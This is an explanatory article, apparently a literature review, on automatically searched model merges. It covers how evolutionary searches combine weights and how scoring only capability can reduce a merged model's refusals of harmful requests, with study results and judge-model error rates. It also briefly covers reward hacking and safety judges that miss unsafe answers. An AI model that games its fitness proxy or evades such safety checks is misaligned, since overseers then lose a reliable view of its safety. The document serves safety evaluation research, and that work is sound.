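# Safety of Automatically Searched Model Merges

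## How an automatic search builds a merged model

Model merging makes a new language model out of existing ones without training it. A language model is stored as billions of numbers called weights. Developers who want a model to do something new usually adjust its weights by fine-tuning, which means training it further on examples of the new task. Merging instead takes two or more finished models, called parents, and combines their weights by arithmetic into a single model of the same size. (A rarer kind stacks layers from different parents.) Combining weights needs no training data and, for smaller models, no more hardware than a home computer with a good graphics card. Hobbyists took up merging in large numbers, and *Mergenetic* (Minut, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) puts merges at about 30% of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on the model-sharing site Hugging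 Face.

A merge's recipe specifies which parent models to combine, how much weight to give each, and how much of each to discard. People at first chose recipes by intuition and trial, but since 2024 programs have increasingly chosen them. Such a program builds hundreds of candidate merges, scores each on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), and keeps the best one, called a searched merge. The score, called the fitness, usually counts correct answers in maths, science or code. It doesn't measure the parents' other behaviour, including any tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and such a search has no step to check whether the chosen merge has lost that tendency.

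### The arithmetic of merging

Most merges start from a family of models with a common ancestor. A company releases a base model, and other people fine-tune copies of it for Japanese, or medicine, or arithmetic. Subtract the base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned copy and the remainder is a task vector, a record of everything that the fine-tuning changed:

τₖ = θₖ − θ_base

Here θ stands for the full list of weights and k labels the parent. To merge, add the task vectors back onto the base, each multiplied by a mixing weight λ:

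θ_merged = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + λ₃τ₃ + …

With two parents and mixing weights that sum to 1, this is a weighted average of the two models, but the weights don't have to sum to 1.

It is not obvious that adding up weight changes should produce a working model. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, offers one explanation: under standard assumptions a task vector approximates the direction in which training on that task pushes the base model, so adding several of them resembles training on several tasks at once. The common ancestor matters a great deal. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give a bound that shows why. If the loss (the error that training reduces) is smooth, and both parents sit near a low point of it, then

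loss of the average ≤ average of the two losses + (L/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where L caps how sharply the loss can curve and the last factor is the squared distance between the parents. Descendants of one base model stay close together, so the penalty stays small. Two models trained from scratch are far apart, and their internal units come in unrelated orders, so averaging them mixes parts that have nothing to do with each other. The bound covers only what the loss measures, though. A merge can satisfy it on maths and still behave differently on requests that the loss never included.

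Three refinements of the basic formula turn up throughout the literature. SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation, treats two models as arrows from the origin and moves along the arc between them. A straight average cuts across that arc and comes out shorter. Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging*, write it as

θ(x) = [sin((1−x)Ω) / sin Ω] · θ₁ + [sin(xΩ) / sin Ω] · θ₂

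with Ω the angle between the two models and x running from 0 to 1. SLERP takes only two parents at a time, because there is no unique way to extend it to three that ignores their order.

TIES handles parents that change the same weight in opposite directions. It sets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero, finds the sign of the sum of the remaining changes to each weight, and averages only the changes with that sign. Suppose three parents change one weight by +0.04, +0.01 and −0.03, and none of these changes is set to zero. The sum is positive, so TIES drops the −0.03 and averages the other two to get +0.025, while a plain average would give about +0.007.

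DARE deletes each entry of a task vector with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p, which keeps the expected size of the change the same. At p = 0.9, about one entry in ten remains, and it becomes ten times larger. The density is the share of entries kept. People often run DARE first and then TIES, a combination known as DARE-TIES.

### One search, step by step

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, ran the experiment that made searched merges popular. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) set out to build a model that could solve maths problems in Japanese. They chose three parents, all derived from Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model with seven billion weights. Shisa Gamma 7B v1 is a general Japanese model, while WizardMath 7B v1.1 and Abel 7B 002 specialize in maths in English. The team searched over ways of mixing the weights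 (parameter-space search) and, separately, over the order of layers.

A search program needs the merge recipe as a list of numbers. Akiba and colleagues used DARE-TIES and gave each of the three parents a mixing weight and a density, for six numbers in total. They also tried finer recipes with separate settings for groups of layers, but saw no notable gain with the data they had and reported the simple version.

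The search used CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over recipes and draws candidates from it. Each of the six numbers in a recipe is initially centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1/6, so most early candidates are moderate mixtures. The number of candidates per generation follows a standard rule, 4 + ⌊3 ln n⌋, where n is how many numbers the recipe contains. For n = 6, 3 ln n is about 5.4, which rounds down to 5, so each generation has nine candidates.

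The program then builds nine merged models and tests each one on 1,069 school maths problems translated into Japanese. An answer counts as correct only if the last number in it is right and a language-detection program identifies the reasoning as Japanese. A recipe's fitness is its percentage of correct answers. CMA-ES then moves the centre of its distribution toward the recipes that scored best and stretches or narrows its spread to match the pattern among them, so if good recipes tend to raise two numbers together, later samples do so more often. It then draws nine more recipes. The team ran 1,000 trials, or about 111 generations, which meant marking more than a million answers, and kept the recipe with the highest score.

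The algorithm uses only that one percentage to judge a candidate, so any numerical measure can serve as fitness. The questions still need to be chosen carefully. The 1,069 problems came from the test portion of GSM8K, a standard set of English word problems. The team first tried the training portion, but it gave inaccurate scores because the maths parents had already trained on it.

The winner scored 52.0% on the Japanese part of the MGSM benchmark, 250 problems that the search had not used. Its parents scored 9.6% (Shisa Gamma), 18.4% (WizardMath) and 30.0% (Abel). Language explains some of this gap, because the marking rule fails correct solutions written in the wrong language, and WizardMath scores 83.2% on such problems in English. Much of the merge's gain therefore came from combining the math skill of WizardMath and Abel with Shisa Gamma's Japanese. The merge also solved some problems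 that none of its parents solved.

Akiba and colleagues also merged the same three parents without a search, using settings from a popular tutorial. DARE-TIES scored 35.2% and TIES alone scored 4.4%. The search added about 17 points over the better of these merges, although careful manual tuning would probably also have improved on the tutorial's settings. Fine-tuning the parents on the same 1,069 problems the search used reached at most 43.2% and often damaged their general Japanese ability.

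The three mixing weights in the winning recipe were similar and summed to nearly 2. Weights in an average sum to 1, so the recipe stacked the parents' changes rather than averaging them. This matters because much of the safety evidence comes from hand-set merges that stay between their parents, and a searched recipe may lie well outside that range. Akiba and colleagues also tested adding parents with no relevance to Japanese or maths, including a German, an Arabic and a biomedical model. Adding four of these lowered the score from 50.0% to 48.4%, and adding eight lowered it to 40.8%. They reasonably take this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that a respectable score is weak evidence about any particular parent in the mixture.

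These 2024 results are from small models, and the scores are unimpressive by current standards. Later searches built on this experiment and adopted its practice of scoring only capability. Akiba and colleagues acknowledge that the study "does not encompass instruction fine-tuning or alignment", alignment being the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend. They warn that merged models may therefore give factually flawed answers, but the passage does not mention harmful ones.

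### Safety training, refusal and judge models

A base model has learned to continue text, and it will continue dangerous text about as readily as any other. Developers therefore add safety training, a round of fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests while still helping with ordinary ones. This training can easily lead to over-refusal, where the model declines anything that looks like a harmful request. *Safin-1.5* (2026) describes pairing each harmful request with a benign one that follows a similar pattern, so that the model has to learn how the two differ in substance. *ReSI* (2026) describes a method in which an expert critiques the model's own answer and gives a verdict on its safety, and the model learns to produce both the critique and the verdict. The training data in *Safin-1.5* also include examples from earlier rounds of safety training, to help the model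 retain what it already learned.

Merging has no counterpart to that last precaution. Safety training is fine-tuning, so its effects sit in the task vector with everything else the parent learned, and a mixing weight scales them all alike. TIES removes changes that are small or that conflict with the dominant sign across the parents, and DARE removes changes at random. None of these operations distinguishes changes that taught refusal from changes that taught other skills, such as long division. This follows from the formulas, which don't show how large the damage is in practice. A parent that never had safety training is a further problem because it has no refusals to contribute.

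Researchers measure refusal by giving the model a set of harmful requests and counting how many of its answers are safe. Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so they usually use a judge model, a second language model that reads each request and answer and labels the answer safe or unsafe. The share labelled safe is the safe-response rate, which some papers call alignment. Others report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Both rates depend on the judge's accuracy. They also need to be reported with a capability score, because a merge that has stopped producing sensible text will rarely give useful instructions for anything, so a high safe-response rate from it would mean very little. Akiba and colleagues built one such merge, an unsearched stack of layers that scored 0.0% on Japanese maths.

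Refusal is also only one part of safety. A model that declines to explain how to make a weapon may still state falsehoods with confidence, write abuse about ethnic groups, or hold detailed hazardous knowledge that a cleverer prompt can draw out. Merging can change some of these properties and not others. In a small test, *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blends two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, back toward their own base models in hand-set proportions from 0.1 to 0.9. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, safety scores fell as the base model's share rose and then settled near the base model's own level, roughly 43–60%. On WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, scores barely moved, and Qwen stayed between 60% and 62% throughout, so WMDP alone would not have revealed the drop in safety on ToxiGen.

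*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* argues that the base model is a "Safety Floor" because it is already public and a blend of it with a safer model can be no worse. That is plausible for the blends in the experiment, but two model pairs and two tests cannot establish that every blend is safer than its base. The argument also would not extend to a searched merge with several parents and mixing weights that sum to nearly 2.

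### What later searches changed, and what they score

Computing time was the first obstacle to wider use. Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025) calculate in *MERGE³* that the original search would take well over a month of continuous running on one RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card, with nearly all of that time spent answering exam questions. Their system tests each candidate on only 20 to 100 questions and estimates the rest using item response theory, a statistical method from school and university testing that predicts whether a test-taker will get a question right from the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. MERGE³ measures the parents' abilities once on the full exam and assumes that a merged model's ability is a weighted mixture of theirs. This cuts the computation needed for scoring by a factor of about 50, but the final score on Japanese maths is somewhat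 lower than with the full search.

The shortcut assumes that the parent models' abilities combine linearly. Mencattini and colleagues accept that merging can degrade performance in ways that suggest otherwise. They defend the shortcut because they care only about merges that improve on their parents, and their tests support it for benchmark accuracy. This defense may not extend to safety estimates, because safety checks mainly need to catch merges that got worse.

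Mergenetic, a software library by Minut and colleagues from the same group, lets people run such searches without writing code. It offers 19 search algorithms and six merge methods, and users can choose models and tasks through a graphical interface. They can also define their own fitness function and optimize several scores at once. The search then returns a Pareto front, the set of candidates that cannot improve on one score without getting worse on another. A user could therefore make refusal one of the scores, although the library's own case studies do not do this.

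*Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) introduces M2N2, a search that keeps an archive of models and repeatedly merges two of them. For each merge, it randomly draws a mixing ratio and a point in the list of weights where that ratio flips. The merged model enters the archive if it beats the worst member. The models that solve a test question share a limited amount of credit for it, so a model gains by solving questions that others cannot. M2N2 also picks the second parent of each pair for being good where the first is weak. With a maths model and a web-shopping agent as parents, M2N2 averaged 63.5% over the two skills, against 49.1% for a layer-by-layer CMA-ES search with the same number of evaluations.

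*Darwin Family* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies automatic search to larger and much more recent models, with 4 to 35 billion weights. Its recipe has 14 numbers, including separate ratios for different components and for six blocks of layers. Another of the numbers sets how much the search relies on a diagnostic that estimates which weights matter for reasoning. The search first screens recipes with a proxy score that takes little compute because it doesn't require building the models. It then builds only the most promising merges and tests them on real benchmarks. The main model, Darwin-27B-Opus, scored 86.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, slightly above its parents' 85.5% and 86.2%. Even so, the family had over 96,000 downloads by April 2026.

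Other groups have replaced the evolutionary sampler. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoGM*, train a small neural network on the recipes tried so far to turn poor ones into good ones. Agarwal and colleagues use Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model of how scores depend on the recipe and next tries the recipe with the largest expected gain. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) repeats a Bayesian search in rounds, each using the results of the one before. EvoGM and some of the Darwin models also make merges out of earlier merges. Kim and colleagues note that merging cannot recover a skill that both parents lack. If the same holds for refusal, a loss in an early round would be permanent unless another parent restored it.

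What these systems measured is easier to compare side by side.

| Search | What the language-model experiments score | Nearest thing to a safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Akiba and colleagues | Japanese maths; general Japanese tasks | None |
| Mencattini and colleagues (MERGE³) | Maths and science questions in several languages | TruthfulQA, only to check the score estimator |
| Minut and colleagues (Mergenetic) | Japanese maths; science questions in four languages | None |
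| Abrantes and colleagues (M2N2) | Maths; web shopping | None |
| Kim and colleagues (Darwin Family) | GPQA Diamond and eight other main benchmarks | TruthfulQA |
| Jiang and colleagues (EvoGM) | Language understanding, knowledge, reasoning, "safety" | TruthfulQA and AbstainQA |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Instruction following, maths, code | None |

None of the seven describes a test of whether the merged model refuses harmful requests. Three of them use TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common errors on questions that many people answer wrongly. Darwin-27B-Opus scored 0.778 and its parents 0.772 and 0.775, which suggests that merging did not make it more prone to common misconceptions, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether it would refuse to explain how to make a bomb. Abrantes and colleagues claim that M2N2 preserves important capabilities that the fitness score doesn't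 measure. Their evidence is that an image generator still understood English prompts after a search that used only Japanese ones. This shows that one unscored ability survived, but not that a language model would still refuse harmful requests.

EvoGM is the only system here with part of its evaluation labeled as safety. Its second safety benchmark, AbstainQA, tests whether a model declines to answer when it does not know the answer, not whether it refuses harmful requests. The results give some reason for caution about using such a score to guide the search. Jiang and colleagues used 200 questions to choose each merge and 1,000 others to test it. EvoGM scored 0.230 on AbstainQA during the search but 0.121 in the test, barely above the best single parent's 0.119. The CMA-ES merge scored 0.075 in the test, below the untouched base model's 0.101.

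## What happens to refusals when only capability is scored

Sakana AI and the groups that followed it report no test of refusals, but Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) ran one in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*. They searched for merges of 7B and 8B models using a fitness score that measured only subject knowledge, then tested each winning merge on 1,733 harmful prompts. In seven of eight comparisons, the evolved merge gave more unsafe answers than a merge tuned by a simpler method. When the evolved merge had three parents, it was less safe than any of them. This is still the only direct test of an evolutionary search, and some features of its design make the results harder to interpret than they first appear.

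### How the test worked

Hammoud and colleagues used five public models. Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct are general assistants that usually refuse harmful requests. OpenBioLLM-8B (biology and medicine), MAmmoTH-2-7B (science and maths) and WizardMath-7B v1.1 (maths) are specialists that refuse less often. They merged Mistral with MAmmoTH, Llama with OpenBioLLM, and Mistral with both MAmmoTH and WizardMath.

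The assistant was the base model in each merge, so a task vector is a specialist's parameters minus the assistant's. With two parents, a mixing weight of 0 produces the unchanged assistant, and a weight of 1 with no trimming produces the specialist.

The fitness score was based on synthetic data. The team showed each specialist three sample questions from its field, then had it write new ones and answer them, which produced 1,000 question-and-answer pairs. A recipe scored well if the merged model gave high probability to each token (a word or part of one) in the recorded answers. Akiba and colleagues had marked final answers right or wrong, but this score rewarded matching a specialist's answer whether or not it was correct.

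CMA-ES adjusted the mixing weights and densities over 100 steps, which took about 45 minutes per merge on four A100 data-centre GPUs. The baseline was grid search, which builds a merge for every combination of a few preset values. For two parents under TIES or DARE-TIES, the team tried mixing weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 with densities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, which gave nine recipes. For SLERP, they tried ten positions along the arc. They kept the grid merge with the highest accuracy on the subject benchmarks.

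The harmful prompts came from the test portion of BeaverTails-30K, a public safety dataset. Each model wrote one answer per prompt, always choosing the most probable next token. Llama Guard 2, a judge model from Meta, then labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Hammoud and colleagues treat a safe answer as a refusal, although a model can also give a harmless answer without refusing.

### The results

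Accuracy in the table is the average over science subjects for the Mistral pair and over medical and biology tests for the Llama pair. The three-parent merge has separate accuracy scores for ARC (school science questions) and WinoGrande (common-sense questions about what a sentence refers to). All figures are percentages.

| Parents | Merge method | Safe responses, evolved | Safe responses, grid | Accuracy, evolved | Accuracy, grid |
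|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, MAmmoTH | TIES | 61.6 | 72.7 | 52.0 | 53.7 |
| Mistral, MAmmoTH | DARE-TIES | 60.6 | 72.9 | 51.7 | 53.3 |
| Mistral, MAmmoTH | SLERP | 71.9 | 75.1 | 52.9 | 53.7 |
| Llama, OpenBioLLM | TIES | 79.8 | 89.3 | 73.2 | 74.1 |
| Llama, OpenBioLLM | DARE-TIES | 80.1 | 89.3 | 73.8 | 74.1 |
| Llama, OpenBioLLM | SLERP | 86.0 | 82.3 | 74.2 | 74.1 |
| Mistral, MAmmoTH, WizardMath | TIES | 49.1 | 76.5 | 56.2 / 73.2 | 59.2 / 74.8 |
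| Mistral, MAmmoTH, WizardMath | DARE-TIES | 48.3 | 72.8 | 57.0 / 74.0 | 59.4 / 74.6 |

Mistral gave safe responses to 91.5% of prompts and MAmmoTH to 64.8%. The evolved TIES merge of the two did so for 61.6%, slightly below the less safe parent, and DARE-TIES did about the same. Llama Guard 2 flagged roughly 665 of the 1,733 answers from the evolved TIES merge, 473 from the grid merge and 147 from Mistral.

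The Llama pair started further apart, with Llama giving 97.9% safe answers and OpenBioLLM 48.3%, but its merges stayed safer. Even the evolved TIES merge reached 79.8%, above the midpoint of its parents (73.1%), so a very unsafe parent doesn't by itself produce a very unsafe merge. The evolved merge still gave about twice as many unsafe answers as the grid merge (20.2% against 10.7%).

SLERP on the Llama pair is the exception, with a safety score of 86.0% under evolution and 82.3% under grid search. This result deserves some weight because SLERP makes the cleanest comparison in the study. Its recipe is a single number, so the two methods can differ only in which point on the arc between the two models they select. The merge found by evolution was 3.2 points less safe than the one found by grid search for the Mistral pair, but 3.7 points safer for the Llama pair. The large safety losses all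 came from TIES and DARE-TIES, whose recipes have more parameters to search.

Safety fell most in the three-parent merges. On their own, Mistral, WizardMath and MAmmoTH gave safe answers to 91.6%, 80.0% and 65.0% of harmful prompts. The evolved merges did so for 49.1% under TIES and 48.3% under DARE-TIES, about 16 points below MAmmoTH, the least safe parent, and roughly 25 points below the grid merges.

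A merge can also score below all its parents without an evolutionary search. Hammoud and colleagues also tested a seven-parent DARE merge that a user had posted on Hugging Face, where it had over 3,000 downloads. Its parents scored between 61.8% and 93.0%, and the merge scored 53.0%. The three-parent grid merges stayed above MAmmoTH, so the result clearly depends on the merge recipe.

### Real questions in place of synthetic ones

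Hammoud and colleagues repeated the capability-only search for the Llama pair under TIES, replacing the synthetic questions with 1,000 questions from the validation portions of the medical and biology benchmarks, which are separate from the test questions. Models from the pool still wrote the answers. The safe-response rate rose from 79.8% to 89.7%, and accuracy from 73.2% to 73.8%.

Better capability questions closed the whole gap with grid search, which had scored 89.3% on the same pair, even though the fitness still included no measure of safety. On this evidence, a search that scores only capability can give about as many safe answers as grid search, and how many it loses depends on which capability questions it uses. The team did not repeat the comparison on the Mistral pair or the three-parent merge, where the losses were larger.

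Another method in the study, LM-Cocktail, helps separate the effect of the data from that of the search. It computes mixing weights directly from how well each parent predicts the recorded answers, without generating and selecting among candidate merges. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so the result is always a weighted average of the parents. Given the same synthetic data, LM-Cocktail produced a Llama merge with a safe-response rate of 92.6%, better than grid search under any merge method, and a Mistral merge at 72.5%, level with grid search under TIES. Synthetic data alone was evidently not enough to cause the drop in the two-parent merges. For the Llama pair, the drop seems to have required both the synthetic questions and a search that could optimize for them. The three-parent result is less clear, since LM-Cocktail scored 62.3%, which is also below MAmmoTH, though much closer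 to it than the evolved merges were.

### What the comparison can show

Grid search and evolution both selected for capability, so the gap between them doesn't show how much that selection reduces safety. Grid search is itself a small automatic search, and the merges it selected had already lost a good deal of safety, with the Mistral pair falling from Mistral's 91.5% to 72.7% under TIES. A neutral control would be a set of recipes drawn at random from the same range, or the average safety of all nine grid merges. Hammoud and colleagues report only the most accurate grid merge, so we can't tell from their figures whether selecting for accuracy made the grid merges less safe, safer or neither.

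The two methods also differ in several ways at once. Evolution tested more recipes and could use values between the grid's preset ones. It scored merges on text the specialists had written, while grid search scored them on benchmark accuracy. The grid's mixing weights stopped at 1.0, whereas Akiba and colleagues' winning weights summed to nearly 2. Hammoud and colleagues do not publish their winning recipes, so readers can't check whether the evolved merges leaned toward the specialists or went beyond them, either of which could explain lost refusals.

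The accuracy results also give reason to doubt that selecting for capability traded safety for skill. Such a trade should have made the evolved merges more accurate, but under TIES and DARE-TIES they were less accurate than the grid merges every time. None of the evolved merges built on Mistral matched its best parent. MAmmoTH alone scored 53.1% on the science subjects and 57.2% on ARC, and WizardMath alone scored 74.2% on WinoGrande. Some of the shortfall against grid search is an artefact, because the team chose each grid merge using the same accuracy scores it then reported, but that doesn't explain why the merges fell short of their parents.

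On the Mistral models, the search improved a proxy for capability without improving capability itself. This can happen even when the proxy closely resembles the real test, as with EvoGM on AbstainQA. On the MMLU-Pro knowledge questions, Jiang and colleagues' full system beat three cut-down versions during the search (0.429) but came last of the four in the test (0.224). A search with a better fitness measure, like that of Akiba and colleagues, might affect refusals differently. The one case in which Hammoud and colleagues improved the fitness data suggests that such a search would do less damage.

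A merge's accuracy indicated almost nothing about its safety. On the Llama pair, the three grid merges, the evolved SLERP merge and the LM-Cocktail merge all had accuracies of 74.1% or 74.2%, but their safe-response rates ranged from 82.3% to 92.6%. A developer who saw only the accuracies would have had no reason to prefer one merge over another.

### One run and one judge

CMA-ES and DARE both involve chance, so a second run could produce a different merge. Hammoud and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. With this many prompts, the choice of prompts should shift a difference between two merges by only about 3 points either way. The gaps of 9 to 27 points under TIES and DARE-TIES are well outside that range, and the two SLERP differences are just outside it. But that range doesn't include random variation in the search, which could be larger. The eight comparisons are also not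 eight independent confirmations, because TIES and DARE-TIES gave nearly identical results throughout, and two of the three sets of parents include both Mistral and MAmmoTH.

Song and Zheng recommend confidence intervals and significance tests for comparisons between merges, which would have needed little extra compute here. Each search takes three GPU-hours, so running every evolutionary comparison five times would take about five GPU-days, compared with 50 for the whole study. The team may have given the capability-only search less attention because it was a baseline for their own method, which adds refusals to the fitness.

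The judge is a more serious worry for the absolute numbers. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested Llama Guard 2 on labelled BeaverTails answers. It passed 39.1% of the unsafe answers as safe and flagged 7.9% of the safe ones. If those rates applied equally to every merge, and u is the true share of unsafe answers, then

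share flagged = 0.609u + 0.079(1 − u) = 0.079 + 0.53u

If Llama Guard 2's errors are constant, this formula implies that the measured gap between two merges is only a little over half the true gap. The 11-point gap measured on the Mistral pair under TIES would then correspond to a true gap of about 21 points.

But the errors are probably not constant. Llama Guard 2 flagged only 2.1% of Llama's answers, which is less than the 7.9% that the formula gives for a perfectly safe model. Liu and colleagues also tested its labels on answers from ten models and found F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, between 70.0% and 88.9%. If Llama Guard 2 labeled the evolved merges' style of answer more accurately than the grid merges' style, some of the gap would come from the judge, though it would take a large difference in accuracy to produce 25 points.

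Newer versions of the judge also make mistakes. *Safety-Flag* (2026) finds that Llama Guard 3 misses 34.5% of unsafe items on average across several benchmarks, with 4.8% false alarms. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) found instead that it flagged too many answers. It agreed only moderately with their hand labels for 100 answers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.42, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement), compared with 0.78 for a classifier built for HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. They therefore counted an answer as harmful only if both judges flagged it. Nobody has rescored Hammoud and colleagues' merges this way.

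### Evidence from newer models

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have replicated the capability-only search on newer models. *Model Merging to Evolution* (2026) describes a more recent evolutionary merging method, MERGEvolve, whose evolved model solved 13.95% of the ARC science questions that all of its starting models had failed. But the work that measures refusals on new merges mostly uses recipes that people set by hand.

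Ma and colleagues give the broadest picture of what a search might find. They merged specialists into three assistants, using four merge methods and five mixing weights from 0.2 to 1.0, and gave each of the 120 merges 400 HarmBench requests in fixed wording. Adding a maths specialist to Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B lowered the attack success rate at every mixing weight, from 20% to as low as 9% for Qwen and from 17% to as low as 7% for Llama. The team attributes most of this apparent improvement to how the judges scored copyright requests. Even so, none of these maths merges failed the fixed prompts more often than its base, so a search for maths ability within that range could hardly have picked one that did.

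By contrast, Mistral's attack success rate started at 48%, and merging raised it to between 51% and 65%, whether the added model was the maths specialist or one modified to stop refusing. This fits the larger losses that Hammoud and colleagues found with Mistral, although they used an earlier version and different prompts. When Ma and colleagues merged Qwen or Llama with a model modified to stop refusing, the share of harmful answers rose steadily with that model's mixing weight, to 61% for Qwen and 54% for Llama. The choice of parent models may therefore matter more than whether a program or a person sets the weights.

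Refusals can also survive a merge with a parent that almost never refuses. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, made equal-weight merges of two versions of Gemma-3-1B. One refused 88.0% of adversarial harmful prompts, while the other, trained to grade how harmful a medical request is, refused 0.8%. The merges refused 81% to 85%. The refusing parent was trained on about 29 times as many examples, and when the team cut that parent's training data to match the other's, the merges refused only 29% to 69%.

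The closest thing to a newer test of selection is *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026). The team fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights into five specialists each, including one for safety. One of their merge methods, Greedy Soup, adds specialists one at a time and keeps each only if the merge's score on held-out questions improves. At 4 billion weights and the standard amount of training, the Greedy Soup merge refused 23.0% of HarmBench requests, compared with 25.5% for a plain average of all five specialists. The team suggests that selecting for accuracy may leave out the safety specialist when including it lowers the score.

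Their full results give little evidence that this is a general effect. They repeated the comparison at three model sizes and eight training lengths. In 23 of the 24 cases, Greedy Soup and plain averaging were within 2.5 points of each other, and in the other, Greedy Soup refused 8.5 points more. The merge method made a much larger difference, since TIES and DARE-TIES both reached 53.5% in the setting where Greedy Soup scored 23.0%. However, this is a weak test of what an evolutionary search would do, because Greedy Soup chooses only which specialists to include, not how strongly to weight them, and the merges made by plain averaging already had few refusals to lose.

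## Why selecting for capability can change safety

In Hammoud and colleagues' experiment, refusals mostly went down under a search that scored only capability. If they had drifted at random, they would have gone up about as often as down. Working out when to expect a decline takes some arithmetic.

Researchers in evolutionary computation discussed the general problem before anyone evolved a merged language model. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, distinguishes two ways a fitness function can go wrong. A negative side effect is damage the system causes while reaching its goal, as when a robot crossing a room breaks a vase that its fitness function didn't account for. In reward hacking, the system's score rises but it misses the goal. For example, when Karl Sims rewarded forward motion to evolve walking creatures in a simulation, the early winners were tall, rigid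 bodies that fell over. Lehman adds that even accuracy on a dataset is nearly always a proxy for what the developer ultimately wants.

Lost refusals are a side effect if the merge really did get better at science, and closer to reward hacking if it didn't. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) makes a similar point about populations of merged models: "selection will improve whatever that criterion measures". Neither argument explains why the unmeasured trait would get worse rather than better, or by how much. Animal breeders use a formula to predict both the direction and the size of such changes.

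### The correlated response

Farmers who bred cows for milk yield alone got less fertile herds, because the genes that raised yield tended to lower fertility. Geneticists call this a correlated response. Similarly, selecting merges for capability can change their safety.

Suppose a search draws candidate merges at random. Let F be a candidate's fitness and S its safe-response rate, and suppose the two follow a bivariate normal distribution, meaning that each is bell-shaped and a single correlation, ρ, describes how they vary together. The average safety of all candidates with fitness f then lies on a straight line:

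E[S | F = f] = μ_S + ρ · σ_S · (f − μ_F) / σ_F

Here μ stands for an average and σ for a standard deviation, or spread. The last part, (f − μ_F) / σ_F, is the number of standard deviations by which a candidate's fitness beats the average. The search keeps the candidate with the highest fitness, so the expected value of that part is the expected largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Breeders call this number the selection intensity, i. Putting it into the line gives

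expected shift in safety = ρ · σ_S · i

The intensity depends only on how many candidates the search compares. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, approximate it as (0.2069 · ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. That comes to about 1.49 for nine candidates, 2.50 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. (The exact value for 100 is 2.51.)

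Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the correlation between fitness and safety is −0.4, the safe-response rate has a spread of 8 points across candidates, and the search keeps the best of 100. The expected shift is −0.4 × 8 × 2.51, a fall of about 8 points. With zero correlation, the expected shift would be zero however many candidates the search tried. A positive correlation would make the merge safer, even though safety was not a search objective. Knowing that a search does not measure safety is therefore not enough to predict harm; high-scoring recipes must also tend to produce fewer refusals.

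The expected shift grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from nine to 1,000 roughly doubles both the expected shift and the expected gain in fitness. Lehman mentions algorithms that settle for a good-enough result as one possible remedy for side effects. Under this formula, settling would reduce the shift, but it would reduce the gain in capability proportionally.

The formula gives the shift from the average candidate, which may already refuse less often than the parents did. This shift is an average over many searches. In the invented example, the winner's safety has a standard deviation of about 7.5 points around its expected value, so roughly one search in seven would produce a merge at least as safe as the average candidate. If the correlation were zero, the winner's safety would be that of a random candidate, and about one search in six would pick a merge at least 8 points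 below average. The result of a single search is therefore weak evidence about ρ.

CMA-ES selects repeatedly, so shifts in safety can add up over generations. But the candidates become more alike as the search converges. A correlation between capability and safety among the early candidates may not hold among the late ones, which are all quite good and may differ in score mostly by chance.

None of the papers on the searches described so far reports the correlation between fitness and refusals. A team could easily measure it by building merges from 50 random recipes and scoring each merge on both. That would be enough data to tell a correlation of −0.4 from zero.

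The nearest available figures come from Automerger, a program that Maxime Labonne ran on Hugging Face in 2024. It picked two models at random from the top 20 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, merged them with fixed settings using SLERP (40% of the time) or DARE-TIES (60%), and published the result. *A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging* (2024) collects the scores of 110 of these merges. Scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, correlated at about −0.6 with scores on GPT4All, a collection of common-sense and reading tests, and at about −0.4 with scores on AGIEval, which draws on law and maths exams. If the formula held, the merge with the highest GPT4All score would score about 1.5 standard deviations below average on TruthfulQA.

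That is a large shift, but there are reasons to be careful with it. TruthfulQA doesn't measure refusals, and its scores in this sample have a long tail, so the normal distribution is a poor fit. The parents also came from the top of a leaderboard that ranked models by an average including TruthfulQA. Top-ranked models that are weaker on one test tend to be stronger on another, because otherwise their average would be too low. Some of the negative correlation may therefore come from how the parents were selected rather than from merging. Still, the figures show that a strong negative correlation between two desirable traits can occur among real merges.

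Hammoud and colleagues' search may have selected for less safe merges because its fitness used the specialists' own answers. It therefore favoured merges that resembled the specialists, which refused less often than the assistant. This is an inference from the design, and it can't be the whole explanation, since resembling a specialist should not make a merge less safe than that specialist.

### Selection on luck

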